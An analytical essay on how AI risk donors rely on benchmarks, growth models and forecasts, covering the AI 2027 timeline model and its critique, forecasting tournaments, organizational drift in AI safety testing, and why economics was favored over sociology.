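Coefficient Giving counts a year of healthy life as about equal to doubling one person's income for three years. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration, which means comparing different things according to a common metric. Someone has to choose the unit, standardize the records and persuade others to accept the result. Whoever chooses the unit also decides which differences will count, so Espeland and Stevens see commensuration as a form of power. People contest that power when they call a forest or a sacred site priceless.

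Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and archives to trace how AI research came to rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. From the early 1960s, the American defense research agency DARPA gave a few leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so they watched how confident the researchers seemed when presenting them and how other grantees reacted.

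In 1985, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest in which the most accurate program on unseen data would win the grant. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical speech recognition system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. The statistical system won easily the next year, and the contests settled years of argument over the two approaches.

Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with much of AI's later progress, but also blame them for a "monoculture" in which researchers build ever-larger models and neglect other goals, such as explaining what a model does. Critics of quantitative grantmaking can cite the monoculture, but the history also supports the donors, since money mostly went to an inner circle before DARPA had a score to go by. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, give another example of what a common test can reveal. In the 1960s, a method for reading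 handwritten characters that its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate scored only 19.6% on a shared dataset.

The way people construct a single score affects what it hides. GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, has nine tasks, and Campolo (2025) notes in *State-of-the-Art* that the overall score is their unweighted average. A model that scores 80 on every task ties with one that scores 90 on eight and zero on the ninth, which would mislead a donor who cares mainly about the ninth. In *Human Tests for Machine Models*, Kohavi and Weichselbraun used methods from anthropology to study how volunteers built a larger test called BIG-bench. The volunteers based their tasks on everyday ideas of what language and intelligence are. Anyone who combines such tests into an index of AI's abilities builds those choices into the index.

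### Organizations that drift into accidents

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier they had to prove that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

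The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept departures from their own safety standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. This can happen without anyone being reckless. The people who approved the Challenger launch followed the procedures and believed it was safe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and finds all four of the warning signs it identifies: pressure to release products, a habit of treating past success as proof of safety, information that doesn't reach the people who could act on it, and overseers who lose their independence. Every release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though the next model is more capable. The companies also define, run and enforce many of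 their own evaluations. Boeing was in a similar position with the 737 MAX, since its employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator.

A review of 33 studies in industries such as oil, nuclear power and health care supports the general pattern, finding these dynamics in every sector it covered. The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely on published material, such as statements by safety researchers who resigned, and didn't observe decisions inside the companies. They chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that these cases can show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

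### From a finding to a grant

Defenders of quantitative grantmaking can reasonably reply that a donor can't easily act on these arguments. Barkett and colleagues don't estimate the chance of an accident, and Jedlička adds to the list of possible futures without ranking them. Forecasts may speed up AI or slow it down, and oil may harm democracy or help it. A theory that fits either outcome is little help to someone choosing between two applicants. Koch and Peterson point out that, in science generally, scholars can weigh a piece of work against many values over many years, but funders usually want a clear answer soon.

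Some of this research is more useful than the reply suggests because it specifies when an effect should appear. For example, other researchers can check Andersen and Ross's claim about oil after nationalization.

A qualitative finding can also change a decision without supplying a precise number. In the invented example of a donor with $10 million, a team that tests AI models would save 4,000 expected lives if AI was probably coming soon, and bed nets would save 2,000. Suppose the estimate for the team assumed that companies hold back every model that fails. If they hold back only a quarter of them, the team saves 1,000 lives and bed nets are the better grant. So the donor only needs to know whether companies hold back more or less than half of the models that fail.

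Organizational sociology is directly relevant to that question. At NASA and Boeing, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers used the same channels to overrule them. These cases give donors reason to expect a company to act on fewer warnings when its testers depend on it for money or approval. Barkett and colleagues also conclude that new rules alone are unlikely to stop the drift, because it happens while people are following the rules. That is a reason to fund a testing team that takes no money from AI companies and can publish its findings, rather than a longer testing manual for a company to apply to itself.

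A donor can make both of those things conditions of the grant, but cannot give the team access to the models. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't need a developer's cooperation, and that would probably take a law. If moving $2 million from the testing team to a group working on such a law cut what the team achieved by a fifth, the whole grant would beat bed nets only if companies acted on bad results more than about 63% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do. A sociologist could start by finding out what testers had warned about in each past release and what the company did next.

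## How precise and how accurate the forecasts are

Critics say that the forecasts donors paid for are more exact than anyone's knowledge of the subject justifies, and that they turned out wrong. A forecast can have one fault without the other. Someone who expects an AI model to score between 10% and 60% on a test, and sees it score 58%, centered the range too low but did not claim to know much. If the model instead scored 33%, a forecast of 30% to 32% would be nearly right, but its range would be too narrow for what the forecaster knew.

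### Three guesses multiplied together

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying probabilities, as does Davidson's lower bound of 10% for explosive growth. Suppose a donor wants to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 30 years. The donor splits the question into three smaller questions and, for each one, makes a low, a middle and a high guess that seem equally plausible.

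| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI arrive within 30 years? | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| If it does, will people lose control of it? | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| If they do, will that cause a catastrophe? | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| All three multiplied | 0.012% | 0.6% | 22.5% |

The highest result is almost 1,900 times the lowest. If the three guesses are independent, the average of the 27 possible combinations is 2.6%, more than four times the middle result. Twenty of the 27 are below that average. The three combinations in which both of the last two guesses are 50% account for about two-thirds of the average. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the donor could honestly report 6 million expected deaths, using the middle result, or 26 million, using the average.

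*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by a donor called the Future Fund, made this argument with real estimates. Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A donor who wants to save the most lives in expectation still needs the average, but it depends mostly on the highest guesses, which have the least evidence behind them. If the donor lowers the two guesses of 50% to 30%, the average falls from 2.6% to 1.2%, while the middle result stays at 0.6%.

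The calculation itself may also be wrong. It omits gradual disempowerment, in which people might lose control without any single moment when it happens. Suppose the donor sees a 20% chance that the three questions miss something this important, and that in that case the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 30%. The overall estimate then ranges from 2% to 8%, and further work on the three questions won't narrow that range.

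The better-known models, such as Davidson's takeoff model, give ranges. Much of the false precision appears later, when people quote only the median. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have guaranteed a correct answer with "0% to 100%", but they gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

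### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, made the broadest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction from AI.

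One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the answer by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

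The second way to make a forecast is to work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though this has never happened, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls as size increases. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, like those in Cotra's report, rest on much less certain assumptions and don't address whether people could control AI.

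A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of how good their judgment is about very rare events. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, the penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million. A forecaster who says 1% has overstated it by a factor of 10,000, but if the disaster doesn't happen, the penalty is only 0.01. Saying 70% instead of 71% about an event that does happen raises the penalty by more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than someone who always gives the true probability, or about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

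Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but by their own argument nobody can measure the bias. One reader replied under the essay that if the risk is unknown, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident either that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would probably make things worse, as they claim.

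Their objection is mainly about governments, which owe citizens a justification for limiting their freedom. They accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers, a group that includes donors. A foundation doesn't need to persuade every reasonable person before it makes a grant. But the forecast it relies on may be little better than a guess, and in the donor's calculation above, guessing 50% instead of 2% for a single step changes the result 25-fold.

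### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In the story, whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. None of the authors thought 2027 was the median date for superintelligence, but they considered it a serious possibility. One of them, Eli Lifland, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that his team had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. The AI Futures Project published the story in April 2025 with five research appendices and its simulation code, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

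In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, went through the code behind one AI 2027 appendix. The appendix forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's measurements of AI models' "time horizons." In early 2025 the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning that they succeeded at four out of five tasks that take a skilled person that long. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each chose the time horizon at which a model would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They assumed that the time horizon would first double in 4.5 months. In about 40% of their simulations it then kept doubling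 at a steady rate, and in about another 40% each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

The choice between these two curves moves the date by more than a year, and on the faster curve it matters much less where the forecaster sets the threshold. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out any help that AI gives to AI research, the waiting times are:

| How the time horizon grows | Until 1.5 months of work | Until 10 years of work |
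|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The second curve also has a strange property. The total time for all future doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for uncertainty about the 4.5 months but fixed the 10% exactly. This is false precision in a strict sense, because the 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model and they had little evidence for it.

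titotal found other faults. When run backward, the model implied that AI research in 2025 was moving about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although Jurkovic's own guess was 3% to 30%. The more elaborate method described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgment. A graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model at all. And METR had only 11 data points. To show how little these could settle, titotal fitted two curves that matched them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

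Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied the same day. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they did not agree that the model was bad. AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that the alternative to modeling the future of AI is "vibes", and that vibes and a model are better than vibes alone. It compares the project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course.

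Lifland was already revising the model when the critique appeared. The new version included uncertainty about the 10% and moved the median arrival of superhuman coders to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, though it still gave them a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

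Other readers disagree about what the faults imply. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises the critique but finds it too strict in places about how closely a model must match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical points but disputes titotal's advice to avoid basing life decisions on such models and to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed with the advice but pointed out that it is hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely different outcomes are.

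A commenter on the critique answered that a bad model can be worse than none, because its apparent rigor persuades people. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. In the 2010s, European politicians used a paper on government debt to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

In the same discussion, Anthony DiGiovanni suggested that people could keep a range of probabilities instead of turning such uncertainty into a single one, and prefer one action only if it is better across the whole range. For the donor with $10 million in the earlier example, bed nets were the better grant if AI would probably arrive late, and the team that tests AI models was better if AI would probably arrive soon. If the donor's range includes both views, the rule favors neither grant, and the donor may choose either. Ryan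 Greenblatt objected that an honest range would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 on almost any question, so the rule would rarely favor anything. Both have a point, because the rule would have kept the donor from false confidence about the date but left them with $10 million to spend and no reason to prefer one grant. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from a policy research center at Georgetown University, also promotes ways for risk analysts to describe uncertainty without giving a probability.

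### Numbers that others can check

One of the better arguments for explicit forecasts is that others can check them, and this episode supports it. titotal could find the mistakes because the AI Futures Project had published its assumptions and code. A critic could not have tested a warning that AI might become dangerous "soon". Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar argument against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who has been accurate about AI.

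The Forecasting Research Institute has also had to publicly correct how it described a survey result. In an early survey for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, it described three possible speeds of AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best fit. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a probability. But a panelist who was sure that progress would be slow, and that 23% of the panel would wrongly judge it to be rapid, would also have answered 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed this out, and the institute changed the wording of its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

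This kind of accountability works for forecasts about the next few years. It can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the forecast, and for events expected in 2050 it takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores or economic effects if the question is clear. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

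### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and were paid to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

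By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
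| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average probability was 9.7%, and the specialists' was 24.6%. The four mistakes share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are not separate. A forecaster who gave that cause a 10% chance was surprised once, and one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

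Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about all inventions. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines actually removed 0.01 million tons.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which suit simple rules. Even so, the result favors cheap trend data over expensive panels for questions of this kind, and a donor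 who had bought only Epoch AI's charts might have forecast these outcomes about as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because trained forecasters had done better in past research. The scores weaken that advice for AI, but they don't support trusting the experts instead, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk.

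### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for new forecasts every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts among the panelists, who also include superforecasters and members of the public. The institute can use the repeated surveys to see who was right and who changed their mind.

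In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, compared its forecasts and others with what happened. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts for the first two tests below were higher than most panelists'.

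| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
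| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

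Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise from a low score can signal a large one later.

Todd's essay is an assessment by one participant, who chose which forecasts to discuss, and other evidence is more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, respondents predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, but too high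 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, where they predicted 88% and the best model scored 81%. Forecasting only about a year ahead probably made them more accurate.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. However, it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

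METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought it much too fast, when the model was close to right. This is a success for the model that titotal criticized. But the comparison covers less than a year, and several of titotal's alternative curves also rise quickly at first, so it can't confirm the part of the model's curve that rises to infinity.

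The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel now expect AI to have a larger impact than they did nine months earlier.

### Abilities and effects

Most of these errors were about what AI can do or how much its makers earn. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by late 2026. The same people can greatly underestimate AI's performance on a mathematics test and still be right about growth, which is a reason not to raise all of their forecasts by the same amount.

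High revenue does not test the theory of explosive growth either. Even $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of world output, and a company can earn it from customers who use AI for ordinary work. In most of the growth models, growth explodes when machines can both do research and produce goods, and that has not happened. The low growth forecasts in the economists' survey by Karger and colleagues are untested for the same reason.

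Faster progress makes early arrival more likely, so it should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. If the donor with three guesses now puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years at 90% instead of 60%, the middle result rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. The other two guesses, about control and its consequences, could each still change that result 25-fold, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about either.

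More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have declared by then that AI with general human-level abilities exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

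## Why donors favored economics

AI risk donors might have favored growth models, compute data and forecasts because they used the results to choose grants. They might instead have funded people whose training resembled their own. Or the other fields may have offered them little, because sociologists and political economists did not apply or did not accept that transformative AI was worth planning for. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

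| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Grants that changed because of a model or forecast | Years of funding without such grants |
| Likeness | Grantees with the same kind of training as the donors' circle, often people they already knew | Large grants to strangers from unfamiliar fields |
| Supply | Few proposals from sociologists, even when donors asked for them | Sociologists with projects ready and no money |

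### Grants that a forecast changed

The best-documented case began with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their forecasts also suggested that progress on these tests was largely unrelated to their disagreement about AI's impact. A participant who feared extinction and one who dismissed the risk could expect the same score, so the result would not change either person's mind.

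In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for benchmarks that would measure how close AI agents could get to doing consequential real-world work. It complained that almost no existing test covered the difficult, open-ended tasks that make up most professions. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, a summary of the call, a low score on a good benchmark should make a very worried expert less worried for the time being. The tournament had shown that existing benchmarks did not meet this standard.

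The head of the Forecasting Research Institute later wrote that the donor had told the institute the tournament "partially inspired" the call. In a companion call, Berger's organization cited the tournament as an example of the expert forecasting it wanted to fund.

One of the resulting grants gave Princeton University $1,045,620 to build a benchmark of software engineering tasks. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents themselves, so the money may have helped make AI more capable. The tournament therefore probably influenced at least a million dollars of spending, though not necessarily for the better. Open Philanthropy might have launched the call without the tournament, since by late 2023 it was already clear that language models were becoming too capable for existing tests.

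The evidence is weaker in other cases. The institute has done commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, but the public doesn't know which grants it affected. Outside AI, one forum commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's research on the difficulty of producing lab-grown meat had plausibly helped donors spend millions of dollars better, because animal welfare donors had good alternatives such as campaigns against cages. Another commenter was less sure that the research had pointed in the right direction.

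Donors have also paid people to examine their assumptions. In 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic beliefs about the future of AI. The size of the prizes suggests that the fund did not want numbers only for show. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid and suggesting that contestants enter Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest.

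Tom Davidson's growth report was similarly meant to check Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines. But his conclusion supported what Open Philanthropy was already inclined to do, so the report can't show whether the organization would have cut its AI spending if he had found the opposite.

### What a forecast is worth to a donor

A forecast can be informative and still not help a donor choose a grant. Suppose the hypothetical donor with $10 million now thinks it equally likely that AI will "probably" come late and that it will "probably" come soon. Doctoral fellowships would save an expected 5,250 lives and the team that tests AI models 2,500, so the donor should fund the fellowships.

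Suppose a panel of forecasters could always tell the donor which view is right. The donor could then switch to the testing team when AI is coming soon, and the average would rise to 6,500 lives. The panel would be worth up to about $1.9 million of the $10 million.

| How often the panel is right | Average lives saved | Most the donor should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5,250 | Nothing |
| 90% | 5,975 | $1.2 million |
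| 100% | 6,500 | $1.9 million |

A panel that is right 75% of the time would not affect the donor's decision. Even when it says AI is coming soon, the fellowships would still save slightly more lives (3,375 against 3,250), so the donor would fund them either way. The panel would have to be right about 76% of the time to change the grant.

Coefficient Giving's forecasting program spent $15.9 million in 2025, equal to about 4.5% of the organization's AI safety commitments that year. That is a reasonable price if forecasts sometimes redirect large grants, but not if they never do. The shortage of documented cases is therefore a serious problem for the explanation that donors funded this work because they used it.

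### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which became inactive on 30 March. It gave no reason in its notice, but said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including the one for transformative AI.

In the fund's last call for proposals, its staff asked for forecasts that could guide action, which suggests they thought these were lacking. They noted that most people would not know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. They preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. They also favored applicants who had worked with important decision-makers or could show that such people wanted the product. The staff probably wanted this evidence because they had not seen much demand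 in a decade of forecasting grants.

Forecasting projects can still seek grants after the fund's closure, but they now compete with safety research and policy work rather than mainly with each other. One forum commenter expected this to make the grants more useful. Other donors are still interested, since *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting among the fields the new fund will support.

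*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* went further and called for donors to end their support. It compared forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems to solve with it. It argued that if forecasts were very useful, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms, tournaments and software. It said forecasters could point to nothing like the roughly 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities. It accepted that hits-based giving may have justified the first grants, but said that this approach also requires donors to stop funding bets that fail.

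To support the estimate of nearly $100 million, the author listed the Swift Centre, which helps organizations use forecasts, among groups that had received millions. A member of the Swift Centre replied that it had received far less and earned most of its income from clients. The author accepted the correction and explained that the totals came from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. Removing a few million dollars barely changes the estimate, but an error about one of the few groups named in the essay is a reason to treat the whole figure as rough. The member still agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things.

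The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior American national security officials, but could not publish most of the details. The head cited the call for benchmarks as one of the few cases the institute could discuss openly, and argued that the institute should be compared with Epoch AI or a think tank, whose effects are just as widely spread and hard to measure. That comparison is fair to the institute, but it also means that donors have poor evidence about think tanks.

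The institute's head also conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream", that superforecasters' and experts' predictions of AI progress had been disappointing, and that researchers still struggled to match conditional forecasts to what decision-makers needed.

Outsiders can't judge the confidential cases, but the institute has shown its funders details of them. Coefficient Giving, its largest known funder, then closed the separate fund and kept the grants it considered most important. That decision is consistent with its staff having found some of the work useful and much of it less so.

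A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. While investigating a large grant for a forecasting group at a security think tank, the grantmaker found that almost everyone interviewed cared more about the process, such as writing clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open, than about the final probability. If the process is the main benefit, donors had less reason to prefer forecasters to other people who are good at running a structured argument.

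### People like the donors

The essay suggested that the grants continued anyway because forecasting had become part of effective altruist culture, like living in group houses, and people enjoyed it.

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying this culture at Princeton in 2022 with four colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, as an ethnography, a close observational study of how a group lives or works. Ahmed's team started from the Future Fund's grants and interviewed people in the field. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, the team studied community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

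One study concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforced each other. A student might read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join a web forum, enter a prize competition and then get a job at an organization with the same donors. The study also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming an intellectual monoculture.

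In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the people drawn to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She thought the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggested.

Most of the subjects on Ahmed's list rely on mathematics. People trained in them can follow a growth model or a compute trend and check the arithmetic, but may not know how to tell a good set of interviews from a bad one. Economics itself isn't on the list, so shared mathematical training seems a better explanation for the donors' preference than economists funding other economists. It also fits the grant amounts better. Epoch AI, which works mostly with data and models, received about 40 times as much from Coefficient Giving as the six grants to university economists combined.

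Ahmed's study is limited evidence about grants because it describes one community without a comparison group. Donors who fund climate research may be just as fond of people like themselves. Ahmed is also an open critic who says much of the alarm about AI is hype, though she found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest."

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more sympathetic account that agrees on the main point. Researchers and funders in the field often live, work and socialize together in a few cities. An independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team explained that they could simply message people they knew but had to vet strangers. METR hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving and another funder. Transformer adds that such ties save time in a fast-moving field but also lead people to mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient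 Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. But the article is mainly about technical research and does not cover how donors chose economists.

### Economists' standing

Some of the donors' preference for economics may come from outside their circle. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) describes an unspoken ranking of the social sciences with economics at the top. It cites a survey from the early 2000s in which 77% of graduate students in elite economics programs agreed that economics was the most scientific social science.

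The ranking also appears in citations. Between 2000 and 2009, 2.3% of the references in the leading American sociology journal were to the top 25 economics journals, while only 0.3% of the references in the *American Economic Review* were to the top 25 sociology journals. A grantmaker who learned about social science by following the references in leading economics papers would therefore rarely find an article from those sociology journals. In a 2006 survey, 57.3% of economists rejected the idea that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 25.3% of sociologists. The survey approached only 100 people in each field, and about half of them answered.

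Fourcade and colleagues also describe a study of fellowship panels that covered several disciplines. Economists on the panels largely agreed about what made a good proposal, even outside their own field. Judgments in most other social sciences were more divided, which makes it harder for outsiders to identify the important work. This matters a great deal to a small staff with hundreds of millions of dollars to give away. They will probably hear much the same answer from any three economists they ask about an applicant, while three sociologists may give them three different, well-argued answers.

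Economists are also more eager to give advice. Fourcade and colleagues describe a "fix it" culture in which economists often build models with a benevolent planner who makes society better off, as in Epoch AI's growth model. Sociologists were most likely to call themselves "social critics" and scientists, and rarely proposed remedies. In 2012 American economics teachers earned an average of $103,000 and sociologists $76,000, so price does not explain why donors favored economists.

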